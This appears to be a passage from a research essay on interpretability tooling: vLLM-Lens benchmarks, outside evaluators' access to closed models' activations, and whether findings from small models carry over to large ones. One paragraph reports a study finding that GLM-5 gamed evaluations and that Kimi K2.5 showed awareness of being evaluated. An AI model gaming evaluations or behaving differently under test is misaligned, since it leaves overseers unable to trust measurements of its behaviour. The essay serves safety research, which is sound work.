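The developers tested vLLM-Lens by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model on one GPU and capturing every token's activation at one layer. It was 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. Capturing the activations made vLLM only about 20% slower.

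They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with several large models. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 H100s. Gemma 3 27B took about 2 minutes on two H100s. With software this fast, running time is no longer a good reason to avoid the largest open models, although lack of access to 16 H100s still is.

The developers of vLLM-Lens caution that the speed tests may have favoured it, because they had tuned it on the same computer cluster. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and about half as fast on four. They did not test NNsight's remote execution, its main attraction for researchers without GPUs. However, they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in safety tests that mix steering, probing and ordinary questions.

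vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream. That is enough to extract difference-in-means directions, train probes on the saved activations, and steer. It is not enough to study the neurons inside a layer or the output of individual attention heads, unless someone extends the code. vLLM also doesn't compute gradients, so methods that optimise a direction by its effect on the output need a different tool. NNsight can handle all of these, and its developers say that it supports any experiment one could write with standard PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build models.

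An add-on also depends on the program it extends. The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s used another program, SGLang, after a memory bug stopped vLLM from loading the weights. A researcher using vLLM-Lens on the same processors would have had enough memory but could not have analysed K3 until someone fixed the bug.

### Closed models

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send and receive text, but NDIF points out that they cannot observe or change the computations in between. Researchers inside the companies have that access. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, ran their Jacobian lens experiments on Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can repeat the method only on other models.

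Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a developer could allow outside experiments and keep its weights secret by running a service like NDIF on its own servers. Outsiders could still learn the model's d and its number of layers from a full set of activations.

That matters for the access Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). That article and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* both report that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Neither mentions activations. The internal tools might provide them, but Anthropic might also withhold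 them because of the ban on architectural details. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. That reasoning is text, so it can't be used to measure angles between concept directions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, depending on the assessment. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and anyone allowed to run their own code on it could compute the model's activations. But METR's agreement describes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which suggests generating text from them.

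The agreement with Goodfire comes closest to covering activations. Its researchers will work at OpenAI and "analyze model internals", according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This almost certainly includes activations, since interpretability researchers could do little without them, but the announcement does not specify it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the terms of this assessment the vaguest of the four. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. If it publishes an angle between two directions in an OpenAI model, other researchers will have no way to check it.

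### Do findings from small models carry over?

The limits on access would matter less if large models arranged their concepts in the same way as small ones. Some results do hold across sizes. For example, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted how well probes transfer in models with 7, 8 and 70 billion weights. But that relationship follows mathematically whenever the activations meet certain conditions, so although it is a reason to trust the measurement in a larger model, it gives no reason to expect the same angles there.

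The angles between concept directions can vary a lot even between models of similar size. For example, the directions for giving in on facts and on opinions were close together in Gemma-3-12B but almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B. A difference between a small Gemma and a large Llama could therefore come from the model family, the training or the size, and comparing only those two models would not show which.

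Some evidence suggests that model size matters too. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found the same internal features active in each language. They also found that the ability to work across languages increased with model size, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. If larger models share more concepts between languages, directions for the same concept in English and French should be closer in a large model than in a small one. A study of small models would then overstate how far apart these directions are in large ones.

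Very small models have misled researchers before. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that methods that worked on artificially simple models often failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Early models may have made interpretation look too hard, too. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, argues that they made neurons look harder to interpret than they are, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Other researchers dispute how clean the neurons are, but if Cammarata is right, the smallest models are a poor guide to how interpretable neurons are in larger ones.

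Some behaviours may not appear in small models. Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion weights, gamed evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion weights, showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. A small model may still have a direction for texts about tests, because it can represent the idea of a test without behaving differently when tested. But studying more small models cannot replace studying a large one that shows the behaviour, because a contrast set needs examples of the behaviour, and a steering experiment cannot show what suppresses it in a model that never does it.

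Comparisons between model sizes also tend to mix size with precision, because researchers often run small models at 16 bits and large ones at 4. Even two 4-bit models can differ in how much of the model is rounded. In the version of Kimi K2 that Brauer and colleagues used, rounding affected only the experts that the model selects for each token, and attention stayed at 16 bits. In their version of DeepSeek V3, they describe only one part of attention as kept at 16 bits. Running the small model at both 16 and 4 bits would show how much of a difference between models could come from rounding.

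A fair test would use one family of models in several sizes, with the same contrast sets, formula and precision, and compare layers at the same relative depth. In each model, we can compute the cosines between the directions for the same pairs of concepts, correct them for noise, and see whether pairs that are close in one model are also close in the others. We cannot take the cosine between a direction in an 8B model and one in a 70B model, because the vectors have different numbers of components. Agreement between the 8B and 70B models would still be limited evidence about K3.1 Pro, because the 70B model is only about nine times the size of the 8B model, while K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, is forty times the size of the 70B model.
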